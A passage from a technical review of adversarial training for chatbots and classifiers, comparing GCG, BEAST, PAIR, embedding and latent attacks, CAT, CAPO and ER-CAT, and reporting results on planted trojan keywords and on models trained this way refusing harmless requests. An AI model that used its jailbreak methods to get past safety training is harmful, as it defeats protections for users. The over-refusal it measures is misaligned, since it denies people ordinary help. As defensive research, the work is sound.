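The training loop is simpler than that of R2D2. Each round goes as follows:

1. Run the attack on 200 texts from the original training data, against the current model.
2. Add the attacked texts to a pool that also holds those from earlier rounds.
3. Put together a training set of 1,000 examples, with at most 800 from the pool and the rest clean.
4. Train the model on this set and save a copy for testing.

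The model trains on 200 attacked texts and 800 clean ones in the first round, and on 800 attacked and 200 clean from the fourth round on. Once the pool has more than 800 texts, the sampling favours recent ones and those the model still does badly on. The attack also gets stronger during training, from about 8 GCG steps to 64, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped causing mistakes. The smallest models went through 60 rounds and the largest through five, to keep the total computation roughly comparable.

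Attacked texts here are not updated after they enter the pool, unlike R2D2's prompts, so much of the training set consists of attacks on older versions of the model. Only the newest 200 come from an inner loop run on the current weights.

On several tasks, just five rounds of adversarial training cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. These tests used 128 GCG steps, twice the maximum used in training. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved. A spam filter can't do well in this training by labeling everything spam, because the clean examples include ordinary emails.

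Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took more computation, and they used more in total than small models did. Training lowered the attack success rate at a similar pace at every size, so larger models kept any initial advantage but did not extend it.

### Changing the search method

Training on GCG attacks made models of every size more robust to BEAST, and this robustness was still growing when training ended. A model's gain against BEAST depended on its gain against GCG, and larger models got no further benefit from their size.

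This is the easier direction for transfer, because BEAST was the weaker attack. With Howe and colleagues' settings, it tries at most 49 strings for each of 25 tokens, about 1,200 in all. A 128-step GCG search tries more than 16,000 and uses gradients to guide it.

The team also tried the harder direction, training on random strings and testing with GCG. The attack's success rate on small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models, which started out more robust, improved less. Howe and colleagues suspect that models trained on random strings learn something simple, roughly to ignore odd text at the end, and that this helped the larger models little.

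The first version of the study, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, July 2024), had reported the opposite. It found that Pythia models with more than 100 million parameters that were trained against random strings also resisted GCG well. GCG's success rate against them fell below 25% after four rounds of training, while it stayed near 70% or higher against smaller models after ten. But GCG ran for only 10 steps in that test, compared with 128 in the later version. Each step swaps one token, so 10 steps leave a ten-token string fairly close to its arbitrary starting point, and therefore closer to the random strings used in training. That may explain the reversal, though the two versions also differed in the length of training and the number of random strings tried. A weak test attack can make robustness appear to transfer when a stronger one would show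 that most of it hasn't.

### Moving the string

In training, the attack string always came at the end of the text. Howe and colleagues also ran GCG with the string inserted 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness. Small ones gained it more slowly as training went on, and some stopped improving.

How large a model must be to withstand the moved string depends on the task. Models with half a billion parameters in both families were robust to it on spam, but a model of that size wasn't on the much harder task of choosing the more harmless reply.

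No model of any size was reliably robust when the string was at the front. The team ran this test with only one random seed because it requires much more computation. A language model reads from left to right and can reuse its computation for the text before a change. A new candidate string at the end therefore requires fresh computation only for the last few tokens, while one at the front makes the model process the whole text again.

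The same property may help explain the failure. A string at the front can affect how the model represents everything that follows, while a string at the end can't affect how it represents the text before it. A model might learn to discount the last few tokens and still have no defence against a string at the front. The experiments don't test this explanation.

All of these changes are small by the standards of real jailbreaks. The attacker only adds a short piece of gibberish somewhere in the otherwise unchanged text, whereas PAIR rephrases the request. The results also come from models with only two possible outputs. The finding that larger models handle a moved string better gives reason to expect the same of chatbots, but doesn't demonstrate it. It applies most directly to the classifiers that developers place around chatbots as filters, which attackers also try to fool.

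### Who gains more from extra computation

A sufficiently determined attacker can usually get through, so Howe and colleagues also asked how much it costs. For spam, they measured the computation that GCG needed to reach a 2% success rate and plotted it against the computation spent on adversarial training, with both on logarithmic scales. The points for each model lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to

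$$A = k\,D^{s}$$

where $D$ is the defender's computation, $A$ is what the attacker needs, $s$ is the slope of the line and $k$ sets its height. With $s=1$, doubling the defence would double the cost of attack. For every model size tested, the slope was below 1.

Suppose the slope is 0.6, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Defender's computation | Attacker's computation for the same success rate |
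|---|---|
| 1× | 1× |
| 2× | 1.5× |
| 32× | 8× |
| 1,024× | 64× |

If both sides increase their compute 1,024-fold, the attacker ends up with 16 times as much as they need. The slopes were even lower when the attacker moved the string or used another attack, so a defender who trained against a different attack gets even less robustness from the same compute.

The absolute amounts also favoured the attacker. Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk by one of the study's authors on its earlier results, put the cost of defence at orders of magnitude more than the cost of attack. (Gleave also described the slope as about one to one, which was more favourable to defenders than the published lines.)

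Howe and colleagues still think defenders could win in the long run, because $k$ may matter more than $s$. The lines for larger models were higher, so the same amount of adversarial training forced the attacker to use more compute. Suppose that after 1,024 units of adversarial training compute, an attacker needs 64 units to break one model and 2,000 to break a much larger one. The larger model then takes more compute to break than to defend, even if the slope is 0.6 for both. None of the models in the study was close to that point, and the argument assumes that the trend continues well past 12 billion parameters.

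The comparison understates the defender's position in one respect, because the attacker's figure covers a single text, while the defender trains the model once for every user's prompts. At a 2% success rate, an attacker who works on one text at a time would also need about 50 attempts per success. However, an attacker who finds a single suffix that works on many requests also has to do the work only once. Gleave also pointed out that a larger model is a more valuable target, so attackers may be willing to spend more on it.

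The slope isn't a fixed property of adversarial training either. GCG takes a lot of computation to produce training examples, and Howe and colleagues expect that searching in the model's internal representations instead could shift the balance towards the defender. A defender can also use the extra computation when the model answers instead of when it trains. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), from OpenAI, measured the effect of this approach against the amount of computation the attacker used.

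### Training on short strings against long ones

GCG training takes more memory and more time per step as the attack string gets longer, but longer strings also make stronger attacks. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that training on short strings protects against long ones. They say that to withstand strings of length $M$, it is enough for the training length to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$.

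Their proof covers a much simpler model than a chatbot, a single attention layer with its non-linear part removed. Language models use attention to combine information from different tokens. The prompt contains $N$ solved examples of a regression problem. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, $x_i$, with an answer $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, where $w$ is a hidden set of weights that changes from prompt to prompt. The prompt ends with a new $x$, and the model has to predict its answer.

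The attacker adds $M$ examples after the original ones and can shift the numbers in each by a limited distance to make the final prediction as bad as possible. The added examples represent the tokens of a suffix, and the limit reflects the fact that each token must come from a finite vocabulary.

If the model trains against $M_{\text{train}}$ altered examples and then faces $M_{\text{test}}$ of them, its expected squared error in the worst case is at most

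$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

The $O(\cdot)$ notation leaves out constant factors. Only the last term involves the lengths. Suppose a developer trains at length 5 and attackers move from strings of 25 to strings of 100. $M_{\text{test}}$ grows fourfold, so the term becomes 16 times as large. Doubling the training length to 10 divides the term by $2^4=16$, which offsets the fourfold increase in attack length.

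The square-root rule describes only how fast the training length must grow to keep the bound from getting worse as attacks get longer. Against the same attack, training at length 100 instead of 10 would make the last term 10,000 times smaller, so the bound doesn't imply that the two lengths protect equally well. The bound is also an upper limit, so the real error might be much lower, or might depend on length in another way.

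The proof also assumes that neither length greatly exceeds that of the original prompt, and that the permitted shift grows with $\sqrt{d}$. It further assumes that training minimises an upper bound on the true adversarial loss, because the loss itself was too hard to analyse.

Fu and colleagues then tested the idea on five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. These models generated text and had to refuse harmful requests, unlike those of Howe and colleagues. The team trained each model on GCG suffixes of six lengths, from 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked it with suffixes of eight lengths, from 5 to 120 tokens. That gives 48 combinations of training and attack length for each model and attack method.

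When GCG was also the test attack, the success rate rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. These correlations support the general pattern, that success rises with the length of the test attack and falls with the length used in training, more than they support the square root itself. Any success rate that follows this pattern would correlate with the ratio.

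With BEAST and GCQ, another token search, the relation held on some models and not on others. On Llama 3, for example, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.0. Two other token attacks rarely worked after training, which left little to correlate.

For a developer, the more useful result is that training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of every suffix attack by at least 30%, even when the attack suffixes were 120 tokens long. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes. That saves a decent amount of time, but much less than R2D2's shortcut saves over a full GCG search.

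Length mattered much less for attacks that don't use a suffix. The table gives the success rates of two such attacks for different training lengths. One of them, DeepInception, wraps the request in layers of fiction.

| Attack and model | No adversarial training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna-7B | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |
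| DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | 76% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on five-token suffixes gave most of the benefit against PAIR, and longer suffixes added no consistent improvement. The benefit may come mainly from training the model to refuse harmful requests, rather than from the suffixes. As with R2D2, there was no control model trained without suffixes to test this.

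These results and the experiments on classifiers suggest that robustness extends more easily to a longer string in the position used in training than to a string in a new position. But the two studies used different kinds of model, and nobody has yet varied length and position together on the same chatbot.

### Measuring the cost of a successful attack

Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs for GCG, but an attacker could choose a method that needs less. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared the computation used by three attacks on ten open models. They counted the arithmetic operations in each attack, including those of any second model that writes the prompts and of the judge that checks the replies. They then plotted the share of harmful requests that had succeeded against the average computation used so far, and read off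 the amount at which the share first reached 50%.

The attacks were GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, which picks at random from eight fixed templates such as role-play or an encoded version of the request. One GCG step requires the model to process 128 candidate prompts and compute a gradient, while a JailBroken attempt requires only one reply from the model. An ordinary success rate after ten tries ignores this difference in computation.

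The table shows the computation needed to reach 50% on HarmBench, in trillions of operations.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | not reached | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

GCG needed 20 times as much compute to attack the largest Qwen2.5 model as the smallest, mostly because the largest model is about 15 times the size and takes more compute to run. JailBroken's compute rose less than threefold, and after ten tries it still succeeded on 94% of requests. Its templates break the 7-billion-parameter model with about a seventeenth of the compute GCG uses, so testing with GCG alone would make the model seem harder to attack than it is.

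This also matters for the balance between attack and defence. If adversarial training makes GCG take ten times as much compute, but a template that takes little compute still works as well as before, an attacker needs no more compute than before. The lines that Howe and colleagues drew show how much compute one particular attack takes, which is an upper limit on what an attacker would need.

GCG ran for at most ten steps, while a full search takes 500, so "not reached" means only that ten steps were too few. The count of operations also leaves out the human effort of inventing the eight templates, which anyone can now reuse. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tried GCG suffixes optimised on another open model against an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. These succeeded on 15% of requests, and further optimisation on the other model soon stopped helping.

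None of the ten models had trained on GCG prompts, so the study doesn't show how adversarial training affects the effort these attacks require. The last model in the table is a version of Qwen3 with extra safety training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. This training was associated with a lower success rate after ten tries for PAIR (75%, compared with 98% on the original model) but a higher one for GCG (67%, compared with 36%), the reverse of R2D2's pattern. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the training prompts and GCG's strings. That would explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why the model became more vulnerable to it.

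## Perturbing embeddings and activations instead of words

R2D2 takes so much compute because GCG searches among real tokens. PGD on the embeddings avoids that search, but an attacker must then turn the result back into text, and it is hard to do this without weakening the attack. A developer who only wants to train on the attack can skip the conversion, so adversarial training takes much less compute.

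### PGD on mixtures of tokens

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, let each position in the suffix hold a mixture of tokens instead of a single one. A mixture is a list of nonnegative weights, one for each token in the vocabulary, that add up to 1. The embedding at that position is the weighted average of the token embeddings. Half "oak" and half "fog" isn't a word, but the model can process its embedding, and the attack can compute a gradient.

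Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Shift the weights at every position in the direction that lowers GCG's loss.
2. Project each position back to the nearest valid mixture.
3. Adjust how concentrated each mixture is.
4. Take the heaviest token at each position, run the model on the resulting text, and keep that text if its loss is the lowest so far.

For example, one position might have weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 on the four-word vocabulary "oak", "tin", "fog" and "red". If the gradient is 0.2, −1.1, −0.8 and 0.7 and the step size is 0.2, the new weights are 0.36, 0.52, 0.36 and −0.04. These add up to 1.20 instead of 1, and one is negative. The projection subtracts 0.08 from each and sets anything below zero to zero, which leaves 0.28, 0.44, 0.28 and 0, so "tin" replaces "oak" as the token with the largest weight.

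The third step deals with the error that mixtures introduce. A mixture spread over many tokens may work well on the model even if its heaviest token has no effect by itself. Geisler and colleagues measure the spread with the Gini index, $1-\sum_b p_b^2$, where $p_b$ is the weight of token $b$. The index is 0 for a single token and about 0.65 for the mixture above. A second projection moves the index towards a chosen target. On one Falcon model, the projections cut the candidate tokens at each position from about 65,000 to about 10. The attack can also lengthen or shorten the suffix gradually by adjusting an extra weight that controls how much attention the model pays to each position.

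GCG changes one token per step, while this version of PGD can change every token. After 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna-7B, PGD had succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83%, and GBDA, an older attack that also uses weights over tokens, on 40%. PGD took about 28 steps per second and GCG 0.3, so each GCG step achieved far more but took much longer. Across the models tested, Geisler and colleagues found that PGD was up to ten times as fast as GCG at reaching the same result.

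Parts of the set-up favoured PGD. The team attacked 25 prompts in parallel and divided the time among them, and tuned PGD's settings on Vicuna with 50 of the prompts. They counted successes by matching set phrases, which tends to inflate the success rates of all three attacks.

Two later attacks, both from Florida State University, changed how the search stays close to real tokens. Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, drop the mixtures and move the embeddings themselves. They add a penalty to the loss,

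$$\lambda\,\lVert e-\bar e\rVert_2^2$$

where $e$ is the embedding under attack, $\bar e$ is the average of all token embeddings and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Real token embeddings cluster around the average, so the penalty keeps the search in a region where a real token is likely to be near. At the end, the attack replaces each embedding with the nearest token's.

Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, keep the mixtures but replace the additive step with a multiplicative one, called exponentiated gradient descent:

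$$p_b\leftarrow\frac{p_b\,e^{-\eta g_b}}{\sum_{c}p_c\,e^{-\eta g_c}}$$

Here $g_b$ is the gradient for token $b$, and $\eta$ is the step size. Every step ends on a valid mixture, because multiplying by a positive number keeps the weights positive and the division makes them add up to 1 again. Biswas and colleagues proved that the basic method converges for sufficiently smooth models, but the proof doesn't cover the version they ran, which adds the Adam optimiser.

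Both papers used the same 200 harmful requests and report identical figures for GCG and PGD, so their results can share a table.

| Model | GCG | PGD | Regularised relaxation | Exponentiated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.5% | 8.5% | 38.0% | 20.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 25.5% | 29.5% | 63.0% | 31.5% |
| Falcon 7B | 47.5% | 25.0% | 54.5% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.5% | 46.0% | 67.0% | 60.0% |
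| MPT 7B | 43.0% | 24.5% | 52.0% | 45.5% |

PGD did worse than GCG on four of the five models Biswas and colleagues tested. This seems to contradict Geisler and colleagues, who gave each attack the same amount of time. Biswas and colleagues instead gave each attack the same number of steps, and they had to write their own version of PGD because the original code wasn't public.

Another baseline in both papers changes the embeddings freely and converts them to the nearest tokens only at the end. It had the lowest success rate on every model, between 6% and 30%. Finding embeddings that break a model is fairly easy, and most of the difficulty is in finding text that does the same.

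### Continuous adversarial training

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), a method from Xhonneux and colleagues, trains a model on shifted embeddings in the hope that it will also resist text attacks. Users of a public chatbot can send text but not embeddings.

The attack leaves the request's tokens in place and shifts the embedding of each one:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\ \log f_\theta\big(t\mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

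$E(x)$ is the list of embeddings for the request $x$, $\delta_i$ is the shift of the $i$-th embedding, and $t$ is the target opening. The inner loop takes ten gradient steps. For the models with 7 billion parameters, $\varepsilon$ was 5% to 7.5% of the average length of an embedding. The embeddings of other tokens are usually much further away than that, so the allowed set contains hardly any real prompts apart from the original. Robustness within this set doesn't imply robustness to text, so whether it carries over had to be tested.

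The outer loop uses the same three parts as R2D2:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}}=\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid E(x)+\delta^{*})}_{\text{toward}}+\underbrace{\log f_\theta(t\mid E(x)+\delta^{*})}_{\text{away}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The first two terms have half the weight of the third, and the training data contain seven ordinary examples for each harmful request. The toward and away losses both have a cut-off, because in early trials models trained to an extreme away loss stopped answering harmless requests.

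A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It adapts preference training, in which a model learns to prefer one reply to another. The preferred reply here is the refusal, and the loss compares the model under attack with a frozen copy, $f_{\theta_0}$, from before training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^{2},\qquad h=\log\frac{f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid E(x)+\delta^{*})}{f_{\theta_0}(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(t\mid E(x)+\delta^{*})}{f_{\theta_0}(t\mid x)}$$

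The value $h$ measures how far training has shifted the odds towards refusal. With $\beta=0.25$, the setting for the Gemma model, the loss is lowest at $h=2$. If the original model favoured the refusal over the target opening by 3 to 1 without an attack, the trained model should favour it by about 22 to 1 under attack, because $e^2\approx 7.4$. A larger $h$ raises the loss again, which keeps the model from drifting too far from the original. CAT uses ordinary conversations for this purpose. With a smaller $\beta$, the loss is lowest at a larger shift, which makes the model more robust but less useful.

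Xhonneux and colleagues trained five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They counted 234,000 passes through the model for a full run of CAT, 553,000 for CAPO and 166 million for R2D2, so R2D2 needed about 700 times as many passes as CAT and 300 times as many as CAPO. However, they assumed 2,000 R2D2 updates with 32 attacked prompts each, while Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 updates with 8 each. With the smaller figures, R2D2 would need about a sixteenth as many passes, which is roughly 44 times as many as CAT and 19 times as many as CAPO.

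### Success rates under text attacks

The table shows the attack success rate before and after the training, measured on the first 40 behaviours in HarmBench's test set, so each behaviour is worth 2.5 percentage points. None of the attacks in the table was used in the training.

| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% |
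| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Robustness to shifted embeddings carried over to GCG on every model. The results for PAIR were as uneven as R2D2's. CAT nearly stopped PAIR on Zephyr but barely affected it on Mistral, although Zephyr is based on a Mistral model. CAT allowed larger embedding shifts when training Zephyr, which may explain part of the difference.

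Phi-3-Mini with CAPO resisted all three attacks completely. Another attack, which fills the prompt with 64 examples of compliant answers, still worked on it 17.5% of the time, down from 85%. Hu and colleagues later jailbroke CAT-trained models with prompts from a diffusion language model. An embedding attack with no limit on the size of the shift still broke every model, so CAT doesn't protect a model with public weights from someone who feeds in embeddings directly.

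Unlike the R2D2 experiments, this study included a control trained without attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the preference training on unperturbed prompts, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-Mini. With the perturbations, it fell by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 on Phi-3-Mini. The attack in the inner loop therefore produced nearly all of the robustness to GCG. The study tested the control only against GCG, so we don't know whether the same is true for PAIR.

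The team also tried training with one attack step instead of ten. One-step training had sometimes failed on image classifiers, but on Gemma it cut GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points. It reduced the model's general ability slightly more than ten-step training did.

### Perturbing activations

Embeddings are only the first of many lists of numbers that a model computes. Each layer turns its input into new vectors, called activations, and passes them on. Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks the activations instead of the input. If $f$ stands for the layers before the attack and $g$ for those after it, the objective is

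$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the desired output for input $x_i$. The only change from Mądry and colleagues' formula is the place where the model adds $\delta$.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues perturbed activations because later layers represent more abstract features. Many different inputs might trigger the same failure through the same internal features, so an attack on the activations could set off the failure even if the developer has never found an input that does. Some of the activations the attack produces can't come from any real input. The team considered this an advantage because the search isn't limited to failures that someone already knows how to trigger.

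Their attack was untargeted, meaning it made the correct output less likely without aiming for any particular wrong one. They tested it on three kinds of model.

On an ImageNet classifier, latent training balanced clean accuracy and robustness to 18 unfamiliar attacks better than PGD on pixels did. Its improvement was 68% greater, measured by the area under the trade-off curve. Training on pixel attacks made most versions of the model more vulnerable to the unfamiliar ones.

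**Text classification.** On a model that detects descriptions of injuries, the advantage over attacks on embeddings was only about 1%.

**Text generation.** The team taught Llama 2 7B Chat some undesirable text and several trojans, which are hidden keywords that trigger a planted response. They then tried to remove both by training on desirable text only. Training with latent attacks removed the trojans better than training with embedding attacks on one dataset, but worse on another. Under some settings, every method they tried, including random noise, entrenched the trojans further.

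Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks. They found latent training harder to set up than ordinary adversarial training, because the results depend on the choice of layer and because the size of a perturbation has no obvious meaning.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attack a target. Their inner loop looks for the perturbation that makes a specific harmful reply $\tilde y_i$ most likely:

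$$\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

If a model would refuse a request for a pancake recipe, an untargeted attack could succeed by making it produce nonsense instead, while a targeted attack has to move it towards the recipe. In the team's comparison, training against untargeted attacks protected the model about as well as training against targeted ones for some jailbreaks, and much worse for others.

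The attack perturbs four evenly spaced layers of the model at once, only at the positions of the prompt's tokens. For jailbreaks, the team combined it with attacks on the embeddings. They also trained a control model on the same refusals without the attacks. This table gives the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training alone | With embedding and latent attacks |
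|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Many-shot prompt with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

A many-shot prompt contains many examples of a model complying. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply.

Refusal training alone gave most of the protection against token searches, but Xhonneux and colleagues found that training without attacks had no effect on GCG. The two studies used different losses, data and judges, so the reason for the difference isn't clear. The inner loop helped most clearly against PAIR. Refusal training alone raised PAIR's success rate, and adding the perturbations brought it well below the original figure. All of these rates may be too high, because the team checked by hand and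 found that in some cases most of the attacks the judge counted as successes had failed.

On Llama 2, the combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. It needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours, so the practical saving was much smaller than the count of passes suggests. The team found their Llama 3 model fairly difficult to break by hand, but a harmful question disguised as curiosity about school history still worked.

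Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five models in which other researchers had planted a keyword that switches off safe behaviour. Preference training without the keyword hardly helped and made one model worse. Adding latent attacks to the same training greatly reduced the keyword's effect in all five. One model's safety score with the keyword present rose from −12.9 to −8.7 after training without latent attacks, and to 2.7 after training with them. This supports Casper and colleagues' idea that a perturbation inside the model can substitute for an unknown input, although in these tests the developer knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like.

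The method was less successful at making models forget dangerous knowledge. After brief retraining on two examples, models originally trained with latent attacks still recovered about 60% of what they had lost, compared with about 75% for models trained without them.

### Why training on impossible inputs might protect against real ones

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for CAT. Fu and colleagues had studied suffix length using a simplified model that solves a regression problem from $N$ examples in its prompt. Fu and Wang add an embedding matrix $W$ to this model, which turns each example $x_i$ into $Wx_i$.

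During training, the adversary shifts the embedding of every example by up to $\varepsilon$. At test time, the adversary can change only the inputs. It shifts the last $M$ examples, which again stand for a suffix, by up to $\rho$.

In this model, changing an input by $\delta$ changes its embedding by $W\delta$. The singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ of $W$ describe how much it stretches vectors in different directions, so $W\delta$ is at most $\sigma_{\max}$ times as long as $\delta$. A model that withstands every embedding shift up to $\varepsilon$ therefore also withstands every input shift up to $\varepsilon/\sigma_{\max}$.

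Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's expected squared error, in the worst case, is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The bound grows with the length and strength of the test attack and shrinks as $\varepsilon$ grows. For the same $\varepsilon$, it is much larger when $W$ stretches some directions more than others. If $W$ has two singular values, both equal to 1, and $\varepsilon=1$, the part of the bound that depends on them is $2/(1+1)=1$. If the singular values are 2 and 0.5 instead, that part becomes $16.06/1.06\approx 15$.

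Like the earlier proof about suffix length, this one assumes that training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss. It also treats the singular values as given, although they result from training, which depends on $\varepsilon$. Increasing $\varepsilon$ can't bring the bound to zero because it doesn't shrink the second term.

The theory differs from a real chatbot mainly in the size of the shifts an attacker can make. In the simplified model, an attacker can move an input by any small amount, but a chatbot's prompt can be changed only by adding, removing or replacing whole tokens. Replacing one token usually moves the embedding much further than the 5% or so that CAT trains on. The theory is therefore a reason to expect some robustness to carry over from embeddings to inputs, but it isn't enough to predict how much CAT protects against GCG, let alone against PAIR's complete rewrites.

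### ER-CAT and the test on six attacks

The bound suggests that an embedding matrix should have singular values that are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang turned this into a new method, ER-CAT, which adds a penalty for unequal singular values to CAT's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER-CAT}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma\big)^2$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is their average, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the $\beta$ in CAPO. The penalty added at most two to three minutes to training runs that took 6 to 17 minutes.

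They trained six chat models with each method and attacked them with 100 harmful requests. Four of the attacks add a suffix: GCG, BEAST, GCQ and a version of AutoDAN that builds its suffix token by token. The other two are PAIR and DeepInception. They sent every attack prompt five times and averaged over all the replies. To measure usefulness, they counted how often a language model preferred each model's answers to ordinary requests over those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows results for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT, in that order.

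| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Win rate on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 85% / 13% / 16% | 64% / 8% / 16% | 77% / 37% / 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% / 7% / 8% | 56% / 12% / 16% | 91% / 16% / 29% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41% / 24% / 16% | 24% / 13% / 5% | 87% / 68% / 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 3% / 2% | 42% / 5% / 4% | 86% / 46% / 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% / 21% / 17% | 46% / 15% / 14% | 91% / 77% / 74% |
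| Gemma 2B | 42% / 18% / 16% | 21% / 4% / 4% | 64% / 42% / 40% |

CAT reduced the success of both attacks on all six models, except that it raised GCQ's success rate on Llama 2 from 5.6% to 8.0%. DeepInception had worked on 15% to 59% of attempts before CAT, and worked on 8% or less afterward.

It is less certain that ER-CAT improves on CAT. On Vicuna and Mistral, ER-CAT's models were much more useful than CAT's but a little easier to attack. On Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, they were more robust but slightly less useful. On Llama 3.1, the win rate fell by 16 points with little change in robustness, though BEAST's success rate rose from 4.4% to 9.0%.

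Besides adding the penalty, Fu and Wang also lowered the weight of the safety part of the loss, from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT. The lower weight alone could make a model more useful and less robust, as happened on Vicuna and Mistral. A run with the lower weight and no penalty would have separated the two effects. When they varied the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 on two models, neither robustness nor usefulness followed a clear trend. They suspect that the optimiser rescales the gradients and so cancels much of the change. The results are compatible with the theory but are weak evidence that the singular values matter in real chat models.

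### Over-refusal and the loss of usefulness

Xhonneux and colleagues measured over-refusal in two ways, both with the chat template. They counted by hand how many of their 40 harmless commands each model answered. They also counted how many of 5,700 MMLU questions each model refused. The table also includes the MT-Bench scores.

| Model | Harmless commands answered | MMLU questions refused | MT-Bench |
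|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 0 | 7.28 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 99% | 217 | 5.51 |
| R2D2 | 42.5% | 308 | 5.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0 | 6.74 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 100% | 20 | 5.81 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 97.5% | 0 | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 65% | 20 | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 90% | 2 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B | 100% | 0 | 5.76 |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 100% | 5 | 4.64 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 100% | 0 | 4.58 |

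With Zephyr, CAT's lead over R2D2 is large on the harmless commands but much smaller on MMLU. Phi-3-Mini with CAT refused about a third of the harmless commands but almost none of the MMLU questions. A single set of harmless prompts can therefore miss much of a model's over-refusal, or make it look worse than it is in general use.

Refusals also account for only part of the lost usefulness. Gemma with CAPO refused nothing in either test, yet its MT-Bench score fell by more than a point, so its answers must have become worse. Zephyr with CAT scored slightly below R2D2 on MT-Bench.

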